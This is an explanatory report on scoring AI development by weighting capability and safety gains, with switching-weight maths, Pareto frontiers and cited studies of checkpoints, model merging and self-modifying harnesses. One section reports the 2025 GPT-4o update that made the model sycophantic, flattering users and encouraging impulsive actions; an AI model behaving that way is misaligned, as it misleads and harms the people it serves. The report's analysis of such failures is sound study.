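# Combining capability and safety gains into one score for AI development

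## What is being scored, and what does it mean to add the two gains?

Capability tests measure what an AI system can do, such as write working code, solve mathematics problems or answer exam questions. Safety tests measure how well it avoids harm, for instance by refusing to help with a weapon or by keeping to its rules when a user tries to trick it. A change to a system often moves both scores, sometimes in opposite directions, so someone has to decide whether the change counts as progress. The simplest way to decide is to multiply each gain by a weight and add the results. This method is called linear scalarization and comes from multi-objective optimization, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices between conflicting goals.

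In this report, a candidate is whatever is being scored. It can be a partly trained model, a finished one, a change that an agent makes to itself, or a piece of research. Evaluators want different things in each case, which causes some of the difficulty in adding capability and safety gains.

### Four kinds of candidate

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, and developers regularly have to choose which of several to carry forward. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, faced this choice with medical assistants built from four small open models. In each cycle the assistant answered a set of medical prompts, some harmless and some harmful, and a judge model graded the answers. The team used the grades to fine-tune the assistant in two steps, with a checkpoint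 after each, and scored both checkpoints on 1,000 separate prompts:

α × Safety Score + (1 − α) × (1 − ERR)

ERR is the error refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the assistant refuses or hedges on, and α is the weight on safety, which the team set at 0.6. The checkpoint with the higher total went on to the next cycle. "Capability" here means only willingness to answer harmless prompts, so the second term does not measure medical knowledge. The two terms also overlap, since answering harmless prompts also raises the Safety Score.

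Buyers and regulators compare finished models rather than guide training. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public dashboard for them, the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which grades 18 models on 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. The items cover four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of a model. A slider sets how much a model's general capability counts in the overall grade, and moving it can substantially change the models' ranking.

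With self-modification, the scoring happens inside a loop. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which a proposed agent q replaces the current agent p only if a check V(p, q) = 1. q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p), where J measures how good an agent is. The check is sound if it passes only improvements, and complete if it passes all of them. Both properties take J as given, so if agents differ in capability and in safety, someone has to decide what ">" means before anyone can ask whether the check is sound.

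Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, settled it with a sum. Their system uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rewrite a harness, which is the Python code around a language model that builds its prompts, routes its calls and reads its outputs. A new harness replaces the current best only if it strictly raises

R = accuracy + λₛ × safety − λₜ × tokens

where tokens are the units of text that the model processes, and so a measure of cost. They set λₛ to 1. The agent here edits the code around another model, so this is a near relative of self-modification and not quite the thing itself, but the acceptance rule is the same sort of rule that a self-modifying agent would need.

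Research results are the fourth kind. A new method for spotting unusual inputs may do well on a safety test just because the underlying model has become more capable in general. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for a rise in general capability that accompanies a safety gain. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both the safety metric and some correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. They also supply a form, the X-Risk Sheet, for analysing a safety paper in these terms. A reviewer or funder could then judge the work on both numbers, and they loosely suggest a safety-capabilities ratio for this.

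### Gains, weights and exchange rates

A gain needs a starting point. The baseline is the system or method that a candidate would replace or improve on: the current harness in Mukherjee and Tanjim's loop, the existing method in a research paper. The capability gain, c, is the candidate's capability score minus the baseline's, and the safety gain, s, is the same difference on the safety score. Either can be negative. The weighted sum is then

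(1 − w)c + ws

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on safety. At w = 0 only capability counts, and at w = 1 only safety does.

If all candidates share a baseline, changing it adds the same constant to every sum and doesn't change their ranking. It can change whether a candidate counts as progress at all, since that depends on whether its sum is above zero. The choice of baseline also matters when each candidate has its own, as research papers do, so a paper that picks a weak baseline will report large gains.

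A weight is easier to judge as an exchange rate, the number of capability points that one safety point is worth in the score. If safety has weight w and capability has weight 1 − w, gaining one point of safety adds w to the score, and losing x points of capability subtracts (1 − w)x. These cancel when x = w/(1 − w), which is the exchange rate. A weight of 0.5 gives a rate of 1, a weight of 0.8 gives 4, and a weight of 0.9 gives 9, so the rate rises steeply as w approaches 1. In Mukherjee and Tanjim's formula, the multiplier λₛ is already an exchange rate. Setting it to 1 is still a choice, because it values a point of safety the same as a point of accuracy, just as w = 0.5 does.

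Some comparisons don't require deciding how much weight to give safety relative to capability. One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. In Mukherjee and Tanjim's results, an earlier harness optimizer that pursued accuracy alone scored 0.478 on capability and 0.569 on safety, while theirs scored 0.539 and 0.781, so their system is better on these two measures at any weight. DSPy, a program that tunes prompts and leaves the surrounding code alone, scored 0.542 on capability but below 0.75 on safety, so neither it nor their system dominates the other. Hardly anyone would give up that much safety for three extra right answers in a thousand, but that judgment already gives safety a weight relative to capability.

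The Pareto frontier is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), which uses the idea to compare language models on accuracy and efficiency, proves that any finite set of models has exactly one frontier. So two people who have the same scores and agree on which direction is better for each will draw the same frontier, even if they value safety differently.

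### A worked example

Take five candidates with a common baseline and gains measured in points. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Capability gain (c) | Safety gain (s) | Weighted sum at w = 0.5 | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | yes |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | yes |
| D | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | yes |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | no |

B scores one point higher than E on both measures, so it dominates E and leads it by exactly one point at every weight. The other options, A, B, C and D, form the frontier. None of them dominates another, because each step from A to B to C to D gains safety and gives up capability.

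With equal weights, B wins with 6.5, and C, D and E tie behind it at 5.5. C and D each offer more safety than B, but there is no reason to choose E if B is available. A reader who saw only the totals could not see this difference.

### Whether capability counts for or against

In the example, a point of capability raises the score. Developers score products this way, as do Nghiem and colleagues, and Mukherjee and Tanjim, in their sums. But someone who scores a model or a piece of research by its effect on risk may subtract capability, on the grounds that the same bad behaviour does more damage in a more capable system.

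Emmerson and colleagues do this in their dashboard. Their overall grade is

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s and c are levels on a scale of 0 to 100, not gains. The weight w applies to capability, not safety, and the formula multiplies the two parts. A reader who assumed w meant the same as in a developer's weighted sum would move the slider the wrong way. If model A scores 80 for safety and 50 for capability, and model B scores 70 and 20, then A leads by 80 to 70 at w = 0. At w = 0.5, B leads by about 75 to 63 because it can do less, even though its measured behaviour is worse. At w = 1, behaviour no longer affects the score, and a model that can do nothing gets full marks.

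Pareto frontiers can be reversed in the same way. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, describes a "Risk Pareto Frontier" in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. A model is on it if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. This frontier contains the most worrying models, whereas a developer's Pareto frontier contains the ones worth choosing between.

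The results for the five candidates depend heavily on the sign of the capability term. If capability is subtracted, the sums at w = 0.5 become 4.5 for D, 1.5 for C, −0.5 for both B and E, and −5 for A. D now has the best value on both measures, so it wins at every weight and there is no trade-off. B no longer dominates E, because its extra point of capability now counts against it. By Concordia AI's definition, A is the only candidate on the risk frontier.

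Whether capability gains should be added or subtracted depends on what the score is for. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that capability is neither good nor bad in itself, since a more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes and may also do more harm. They advise safety researchers to keep capability externalities small because plenty of people already advance capabilities, so a safety researcher adds most by doing work that would not happen anyway. That is a sensible reason for a funder to discount capability gains. But subtracting them would be a strange objective for building a system, since a change that made the system 10 points less capable and no safer would score +5 if both gains had a weight of 0.5.

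A combined score can also unintentionally count the same knowledge both for and against a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, gives a safety average based mostly on how often the models refuse harmful requests. But one component is the error rate on WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that knows less gets a higher safety score. If a developer included that average in a weighted sum with a general science test, some of the same knowledge of biology or chemistry would raise the science score and lower the safety score.

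### Weight, units and operation

Even when everyone agrees on the sign, a single score depends on other choices, most obviously the weight w. In the example, B wins at w = 0.5, but A wins if only capability counts and D wins if only safety counts, so whoever sets w helps determine the winner.

Giving capability and safety equal weights may not mean valuing them equally, because the effect of each weight depends on how the tests are scaled. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on public evidence about capability and safety, with every indicator put on a common scale. The capability scores range only from 0.86 to 0.92, while the composite safety scores range from about 0.43 to 0.78. (These figures are rough, as 13 of the 70 entries behind the comparison are estimates.) With equal weights, capability can separate two models by at most 0.03 and safety by about 0.17, so the ranking would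 follow safety almost entirely. If the capability scale were stretched so that the weakest of the ten models got 0 and the strongest got 1, the same tests and weights could produce a different ranking.

It may also be wrong to add the two gains at all. At any weight between 0 and 1, a large enough gain on one measure makes up for any loss on the other. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), whose *SAHOO* framework monitors models that improve their own outputs over repeated cycles, write that a system which becomes 10 percent better at coding and 15 percent less truthful has not improved in any meaningful sense. If the percentages are treated as points, the weighted sum is also negative when w, the weight on safety, is above 0.4. But at w = 0.5, a coding gain of 16 points would make the sum positive despite the same loss of truthfulness, and they probably wouldn't accept that as an improvement.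 Their framework tracks quality and drift from the original goals separately, and it stops the loop once drift passes a set limit, however much quality has risen.

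## How does the best choice move as the weight changes?

Candidate B won the worked example with equal weights. Calculating the weight at which each pair of candidates ties shows how much that result depends on setting the weight to 0.5.

### The switching weight

Let candidate 1 be the more capable of the two and candidate 2 the safer, so that c₁ > c₂ and s₂ > s₁. Their weighted sums are equal when

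(1 − w)c₁ + ws₁ = (1 − w)c₂ + ws₂

Putting the capability terms on one side and the safety terms on the other gives

(1 − w)(c₁ − c₂) = w(s₂ − s₁)

and solving for w gives the switching weight:

w* = (c₁ − c₂) / ((c₁ − c₂) + (s₂ − s₁))

Candidate 1 scores higher when w is below w*, and candidate 2, the safer one, scores higher when w is above it. At w*, the exchange rate w/(1 − w) equals (c₁ − c₂)/(s₂ − s₁), which is the capability lost for each point of safety gained by choosing candidate 2 over candidate 1. So candidate 2 scores higher when a point of safety adds more to the score than that much capability does.

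In the example, going from A to B costs 3 points of capability and adds 6 of safety. The price is half a point, and the switching weight is 3/(3 + 6) = 1/3. Going from B to D costs 6 points and adds 4, so the price is 1.5 and the switching weight is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. A therefore wins below 1/3, B wins between 1/3 and 0.6, and D wins above 0.6. (C never wins, even though it is on the frontier; the next section explains why.)

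A and D also have a switching weight, 9/19 or about 0.47, but it doesn't affect the best choice because B beats both of them there. If one candidate dominates the other, they never change order. The formula then gives a number outside 0 to 1, gives exactly 0 or 1 if they are equal on one measure, or divides by zero, as it does for B and E.

The best choice responds very unevenly to the weight. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.59 leaves B as the best choice. Raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 replaces B with D, which lowers the capability gain from 7 to 1 and raises the safety gain from 6 to 10.

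### Each candidate's score as a line

The weighted sum equals c + (s − c)w. For a given candidate, this is a straight line in w, from the capability gain at w = 0 to the safety gain at w = 1.

| Candidate | Line | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 1/3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 10w | 10 | 8 | 6.67 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 7 − w | 7 | 6.8 | 6.67 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6 |
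| C | 4 + 3w | 4 | 4.6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7 |
| D | 1 + 9w | 1 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 10 |
| E | 6 − w | 6 | 5.8 | 5.67 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Highest | | A | A | A and B | B | B and D | D | D |

On a graph of score against w, A's line falls steeply, B's is almost flat and D's climbs steeply. The upper envelope is the highest line at each weight, and it shows the best available score. It follows A until w = 1/3, then B until w = 0.6, and D after that, with a corner at each switch.

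*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same pattern for plans of action, using a mine as an example. Different digging plans yield different amounts of several minerals, whose prices change daily. These prices serve as the weights. The owner can work out in advance which plans are best at some set of prices, then choose among them once the day's prices are known.

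A candidate that wins at two weights also wins at every weight in between. The upper envelope is convex, so a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The candidate's own line joins the two points where it wins, so the envelope can't rise above that line between them. An evaluator who finds B ahead at 0.35 and at 0.59 doesn't need to test 0.4 or 0.5.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use convexity to avoid optimizing separately for every weighting of several rewards. They look for a small set of language models, or of settings for one model, that contains a nearly best option for each weighting. Results at weightings already tried limit how high the score can be at a new one. If an option in the set already scores close to that limit, they don't optimize for the new weighting. On a task that combined a reward for better answers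 with one for safe answers, they started with 25 weightings, optimized for 8 and kept 4 options.

The best scores at different weights are also not comparable. In the table, the best score is 10 at w = 0, 6.4 at w = 0.6 and 10 again at w = 1, although the five candidates stay the same. A developer who changes the weight between two releases could therefore report a higher score without improving capability or safety.

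### More weight on safety never selects less of it

In the example, as w rises, the winner's safety gain never falls and its capability gain never rises. This is true of any set of candidates, and the proof is short.

Suppose X wins at weight w and Y wins at some higher weight v. Let Δc be Y's capability gain minus X's, and let Δs be the same difference for safety. Because X wins at w,

(1 − w)Δc + wΔs ≤ 0

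and because Y wins at v,

(1 − v)Δc + vΔs ≥ 0

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (v − w)(Δs − Δc) ≥ 0. Since v is larger than w, Δs must be at least as large as Δc. If Δs were negative, Δc would also be negative, and the second line would be false. If Δc were positive, Δs would also be positive, and the first line would be false. So Δs is zero or more and Δc is zero or less, meaning Y is at least as safe as X and no more capable.

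A developer can therefore rely on the direction of the change, but not its size. The guarantee covers only the scores in the sum. If the safety test gives higher scores for refusals, raising w will never lead to a model with a lower score on that test, but the model may well be no safer in use. The proof also assumes that X and Y are the best candidates at their weights. Training can miss the best model, so the rule may not hold between two training runs at different weights.

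With three or more terms, the guarantee is weaker. Raising one weight can't lower the best choice's score on that term or raise the weighted total of the others, but the score on any single other term may rise or fall.

Experiments on trained models can still show the expected pattern. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers scored responses with a rubric of weighted items. They changed selected weights, chose a response to each training prompt, and fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models both more helpful and more harmful. Political lean, another item they varied, was largely independent of the helpfulness weight.

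### When the choice jumps and when it slides

The best choice jumps in the example because there are only five candidates. Many developers can make finer adjustments to a system, such as changing the proportions of a data mix, and the frontier may then be a smooth curve with a candidate at every point.

Let f(s) be the most capability available at safety gain s. The weighted sum along the frontier is (1 − w)f(s) + ws. If the frontier bulges outward, so that each further point of safety costs more capability than the last, the sum peaks where its derivative is zero:

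−f′(s) = w/(1 − w)

The left side is the steepness of the frontier, or how much capability developers must give up for a small gain in safety. The right side is the exchange rate. The best choice is the point where the two are equal, and a small change in w moves it a small distance along the curve.

On a frontier shaped like a quarter circle, c² + s² = 100, the best point at w = 0.59 has a capability gain of 5.7 and a safety gain of 8.2. At w = 0.61, the gains are 5.4 and 8.4. This change in weight lowers the capability gain by about a third of a point, compared with six points when there were five candidates.

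On a straight frontier, the best choice jumps from one end to the other, even though the range of options is continuous. If c = 10 − s, each point of safety gained means a point of capability lost. The best choice is the most capable system (c = 10, s = 0) for any w below 0.5 and the safest system (c = 0, s = 10) for any w above it. At 0.5, all the options score the same. The closer a frontier is to a straight line, the further the best choice moves for a given change in w, so two people who use nearly the same weight can end up with very different systems.

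Near each of these jumps, the two options have almost the same weighted sum. At w = 0.61, D beats B by only 0.1, so someone who holds that weight should hardly care which one they get. But few people know their own weight to two decimal places, and most would care a lot whether the capability gain is 7 or 1. If they do, the sum with w near 0.6 probably describes what they want poorly.

Changing the weights in even steps may also change behaviour unevenly. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model answers whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Its answer with equal weights on the two rewards was nearly identical to its answer with all the weight on one of them. Weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave an answer unlike those at either extreme. This is a single prompt, but a developer who tried only the two extremes and the midpoint would have missed that answer.

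### Checkpoints for a medical assistant

Nghiem and colleagues trained medical assistants using eight versions of a training loop, which differed in the base model and in the judge that graded the answers. They ran each version for five cycles, which gave 40 decisions about which of two checkpoints to carry forward, all made with a weight of 0.6 on safety. They then calculated each decision's switching weight, the weight at which it would have flipped, using the formula above with 1 − ERR (the share of harmless prompts that the assistant answers normally) in place of capability.

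Nghiem and colleagues report which checkpoint wins each of 40 decisions at weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Lowering the weight from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the winner in 3 decisions, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 changes it in 14. The same checkpoint wins at all four weights in 21 decisions. They call 0.6 "a generally robust option", which is fair for anyone who might have chosen a somewhat lower weight. That description is harder to defend for a hospital that would have chosen 0.8, since about a third of the decisions would have had a different winner.

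A modest change in the weight can select a checkpoint that behaves very differently. In the third cycle of one version, built on the medical model Meditron-8B, one checkpoint had a Safety Score of 0.70 and refused or hedged on 4 percent of harmless prompts, while the other had a Safety Score of 0.80 and refused or hedged on 40 percent. Their switching weight is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.10), or about 0.78. The first checkpoint scores higher at a weight of 0.6, by 0.80 to 0.72, but the second scores higher at 0.8, by 0.76 to 0.75.

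Some switching weights in these tables are less certain than others. The scores are given to two decimal places, so each difference between two scores could be off by up to 0.01. This hardly matters for the Meditron pair, whose switching weight stays between about 0.76 and 0.80. But in the third cycle of a version built on Mistral-7B, the checkpoints differ by only 0.01 on each measure, so the calculated switching weight is 0.50 but the true one could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The choice between those two checkpoints matters little, because they score nearly the same.

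The counts also don't show what would have happened if the team had used 0.8 from the start, because a different winner in cycle 2 would have led to different candidates in cycle 3. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis keeps the actual path and treats each decision separately.

### Mixtures of merged models

*SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) lets us compare a finite set of choices with a continuous range on the same data. The paper studies model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model by averaging their parameters in chosen proportions. The experiments used two base models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eight fine-tuned experts for each: two for following instructions, two for mathematics, two for coding, one for translation and one for safety.

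They couldn't test every possible mixture, so they tested 36 for each base model: the eight experts alone and the 28 equal mixtures of two. They scored each on five areas, measuring safety as the rate at which it refused harmful prompts. They then fitted a quadratic surface to the average scores and used it to predict which mixture, in any proportions, would score best.

In their main results, safety counts as much as each of the other four areas. If capability is the average of those four, safety has a weight w of 0.2. In an appendix, they lowered the multiplier on safety from 1 to 0 and recorded which mixture scored best. They predicted these results from the existing 36 evaluations, without making new measurements.

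| Multiplier on safety | Equivalent w | Safety expert's share, Gemma (any proportions) | Safety expert's share, Llama (any proportions) | Best of the 36 tested, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 26% | 30% | instruction B + safety |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 22% | 13% | instruction A + instruction B |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 16% | 0% | instruction A + instruction B |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 3% | 0% | instruction A + instruction B |
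| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | instruction A + instruction B |

When any proportions are allowed, the safety expert's share shrinks gradually as the multiplier falls. On Gemma it stays in the mixture until the multiplier reaches zero, while on Llama it drops out by 0.5. When the choice is limited to the 36 tested mixtures, the best Llama mixture changes abruptly at a multiplier of about 0.88, from one that is half safety expert to one that contains none.

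The monotonicity proof shows only that the safety score of the best mixture can't rise as its weight falls. It doesn't apply directly to the experts' shares of the mixture. On Gemma, the share of one instruction expert rises from 45 to 48 percent as the multiplier falls, and then drops to 42 percent.

The exact position of a switch is also uncertain. When Jeong and colleagues used measurements of the same 36 mixtures from different hardware, the Llama switch moved from 0.88 to 0.82. On Gemma, the pair of instruction experts is the best tested mixture at every multiplier in the table, but at a multiplier of 1 it leads a mixture with the safety expert by only 65.34 to 65.19. When the team resampled the test questions 1,000 times, the winner changed between these two in 41 percent of the resamples, so the choice of test questions can matter as much as a change in the weight. The fitted surface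 also overestimated the average score of its chosen mixture by about 2 points on Gemma and 1.4 on Llama.

### Adding a reward to GPT-4o

Adding a new term to a sum also raises that term's weight from zero, even if nobody decided to change a weight. By the argument above, the best choice under the new sum can't score higher on the old terms taken together than the previous best choice, and it will often score lower.

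Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also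 increased sycophancy directly.

This only partly supports the weighting explanation. OpenAI describes it as an early assessment, several things changed at once, and the company gives no weights or reward scores, so the switching point can't be calculated. The primary reward was also not purely a safety score. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. One remedy it lists is to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, which is itself a change of weights.

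Before launch, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and both its offline evaluations and its trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the user results were positive. Recalculating the launch decision with other weights would not have helped, because none of the scores measured sycophancy.

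### Reporting the interval

Saying that B is best for any weight between 1/3 and 0.6 is more useful than saying only that it is best at w = 0.5. This range means B is best as long as a point of safety is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 points of capability.

The lower end of the interval is the chosen candidate's highest switching weight against any more capable candidate. The upper end is its lowest switching weight against any safer candidate. For B, the only more capable candidate is A, so the lower end is their switching weight, 1/3. The safer candidates are C and D, with switching weights of 0.75 and 0.6, so the upper end is 0.6.

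The report should also name the candidate that becomes best past each end of the range and give its gains. If a team agrees that w should be between 0.4 and 0.55, they can choose B without settling on an exact weight. If their range is 0.5 to 0.7, they have to decide whether D's 4 extra points of safety over B are worth losing 6 points of capability. That is much easier to discuss than whether w should be 0.58 or 0.62.

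Uncertainty in the scores narrows the interval that can safely be claimed. If B's safety gain could be anywhere from 5 to 7 instead of exactly 6, its interval runs from 0.375 to 0.545 in the worst case and from 0.30 to 0.67 in the best, so only the narrower range is safe to claim. Adding a new candidate can also shrink the interval but never widen it.

For the medical assistants, reporting an interval of weights would let each hospital apply its own tolerance for risk. Nghiem and colleagues argue that the weight should depend on the rules and risk tolerance of the setting rather than be fixed. Patients may lose trust in a triage assistant that refuses too often, while almost no unsafe answers should be acceptable from a tool that supports clinical decisions. Reporting that the Meditron checkpoint remained the best choice up to a weight of about 0.78 would help both kinds of user.

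A range of weights that works well on one task may not work on another. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task while weighting a safety objective against performance on the task. For each task, they marked the range of weights that gave a worthwhile improvement on the task without much loss of safety. The range was fairly wide for writing code and narrow for mathematics, and some ranges barely overlapped.

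## Which good options does a weighted sum miss, and what does the Pareto frontier show instead?

Candidate C is on the Pareto frontier of the worked example, but it doesn't win the weighted sum at any weight. By the switching-weight formula, C beats B only when w is above 0.75 and beats D only when w is below 0.5, so it can't beat both at the same weight.

### Supported and unsupported candidates

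On a plot with capability gain on the horizontal axis and safety gain on the vertical axis, the midpoint of the straight line from B to D has a capability gain of 4 and a safety gain of 8. At any weight, the midpoint's weighted sum is the average of B's and D's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. C has the same capability gain as the midpoint but one point less safety gain, so its sum is lower by w. C comes closest to winning at w = 0.6, where it scores 5.8 and both B and D score 6.4. If C's safety gain were 8.5 instead of 7, it would be above the line and would win at any w between about 0.55 and 0.67.

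Frontier candidates that win at some weight, such as A, B and D, are called supported. C, which wins at no weight, is unsupported. For any w below 0.5, the sum even ranks E above C, although B dominates E and nothing dominates C.

The same argument works for any set of candidates. All combinations of gains with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. Raising the total moves the line outward, and the winner is the last candidate it touches. A rubber band stretched around all the candidates outlines their convex hull. The line always leaves the hull at its edge, so a candidate in a dent behind the band never wins. Conversely, by the supporting hyperplane theorem, every point on the edge of a convex shape has a line through it with the whole shape on one side. A frontier candidate is therefore supported if it lies on the part of the band that faces higher capability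 and safety, and unsupported otherwise. With three or more measures, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument against training language models with fixed reward weights. *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a much older paper, Das and Dennis (1997), for the underlying result that a fixed weighted sum misses regions of the trade-off surface.

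If the whole frontier curves inward, toward the origin, a weighted sum can select only its two ends. Suppose the ends are (10, 0) and (0, 10) and the best compromise is (4, 4). With equal weights, the ends score 5 and the compromise scores 4, so the highest-scoring option jumps from one end to the other as w passes 0.5. Such a frontier is called concave or non-convex in the literature.

Missing C is no loss to someone who really does value each point of safety at a fixed number of capability points, because that person prefers B or D. But a team that needs a capability gain of at least 4 and a safety gain of at least 7 has only one candidate to choose, and no weight will lead them to it. (Threshold rules and some products can also select C, as the next section explains.)

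### Why not mix B and D?

Someone who used B for a random half of requests and D for the other half would average a capability gain of 4 and a safety gain of 8. This mixture dominates C. If every mixture were available, candidates in dents would no longer be on the frontier, and the weighted sum would miss no good options.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show a similar result for a common way of training language models, in which reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises the model for drifting from a reference model. They describe each policy by a table of how often it takes each action in each situation. Averaging two of these tables always gives a table that some policy can produce. Under their assumptions, every point on the frontier therefore has the highest weighted sum at some weight. The main assumptions are that training can reach any policy, including ones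 that choose actions at random, and that it finds the best policy for each weight. The scores in their proof also include the penalty for drifting, so they aren't raw test results.

Mixing finished systems is usually a poor option. A developer who sends half the requests to B and half to D has released two systems. Their average performance may be good enough for routine work, where small errors add up over many requests. It is much less reassuring for dangerous requests, because someone whom D refuses can ask again until B answers. An agent deciding whether to modify itself also can't mix two changes this way unless it maintains both versions.

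Averaging two models' parameters does not necessarily produce a model that scores halfway between them. Jiang and colleagues tested parameter averaging on Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which an agent trades the value of treasure against travel time. The merged agents were evenly spaced between the extremes but fell short of the frontier.

### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced options

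A developer who doesn't know the right weight might try many and look at all the winners. In the example, trying eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 produces three different winners. A wins four times, B wins twice, D wins four times, and B and D tie once.

Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points on smooth frontiers too. On the quarter-circle frontier from the previous section, raising w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 moves the best point by 18, 27, 27 and 18 degrees. Jiang and colleagues treat the point as moving along the frontier at a varying speed as the weight changes. Their method first optimizes at evenly spaced weights and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It then estimates how much of the frontier's length is covered by the weights up to each value, picks new weights that should divide the length equally, and repeats.

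With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap on Deep Sea Treasure was about 17 times the smallest, and SURF reduced that ratio to 1.45. On Fishwood, a benchmark that trades fishing against collecting wood, evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of only 1.75, so the problem depends heavily on the task.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual faithfulness. The ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but the 2.9 is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.4 across ten batches of prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

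SURF finds better-spaced supported options. But as long as it maximises a weighted sum, no choice of weights will make it find C.

### Do language models have dented frontiers?

A weighted sum provably misses unsupported candidates, but there is little evidence that the frontiers of real language models have the dents where such candidates lie.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, argue that linear weights are unsuitable for aligning models with several human values, partly because concave frontiers "may arise". They illustrate the problem with a schematic drawing. Lu and colleagues give a reason to expect such dents. In online reinforcement learning, a model's random outputs make the relationship between its parameters and its scores highly non-linear and non-convex. But that kind of relationship can still produce a frontier without dents, and Jiang and colleagues prove that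 it does when any policy is available. A network of fixed size can represent only some policies, so dents remain possible.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and adjusted the weights during training. The resulting frontiers dominated those from three sets of fixed weights. When training with fixed positive weights produces a dominated model, it has failed to find the best model for those weights, because any model that dominated the best one would have a higher weighted sum. A dent in the frontier therefore wouldn't explain the result. One cause they suggest is that some objectives stop improving early but keep taking up a fixed share of the training effort.

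Kumar and colleagues report a similar failure when searching for prompts that are both accurate and short. On six benchmarks, weighted-sum searches ended up with prompts from a narrow part of the frontier. The cause could again be the search method, which kept the four prompts with the highest score at one fixed weight each round. These prompts would tend to resemble each other whatever the shape of the frontier. CRAFT instead keeps four prompts that are spread out and, where possible, undominated, so the user can choose between accuracy and length afterwards.

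The most direct measurements come from *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to rewrite a coding agent's harness over several generations. Each new harness was scored on functionality (whether its code passes the tests) and security (whether its code resists a known exploit). On the 30 SecRepoBench tasks that guided the search, the frontier held two harnesses in each of the first two generations. One scored 70.0 percent on both measures, and the other scored 56.7 percent on functionality and 76.7 percent on security. In the third and last generation, a single harness scored 70.0 percent on functionality and 76.7 percent on security, matching or beating every other harness on both.

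The trade-off may have partly returned on new tasks, but the differences are too small to show a real one. On 30 held-out tasks, two harnesses from the same run were undominated. One scored 63.3 on both functionality and security, and the other scored 60.0 on functionality and 66.7 on security. A run on another benchmark, BaxBench, also ended with two undominated harnesses. In both cases, the two harnesses differed by about one task on each measure.

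These frontiers could not have revealed a concave region even if one existed. When only two candidates are undominated, each wins at one extreme of the weight, so a weighted sum can find both. At least three are needed for one to fall behind the line joining two others, where a weighted sum would miss it. Yu and colleagues conclude only that better harnesses often improve both measures at once, and say that reaching concave regions is not the main value of their method.

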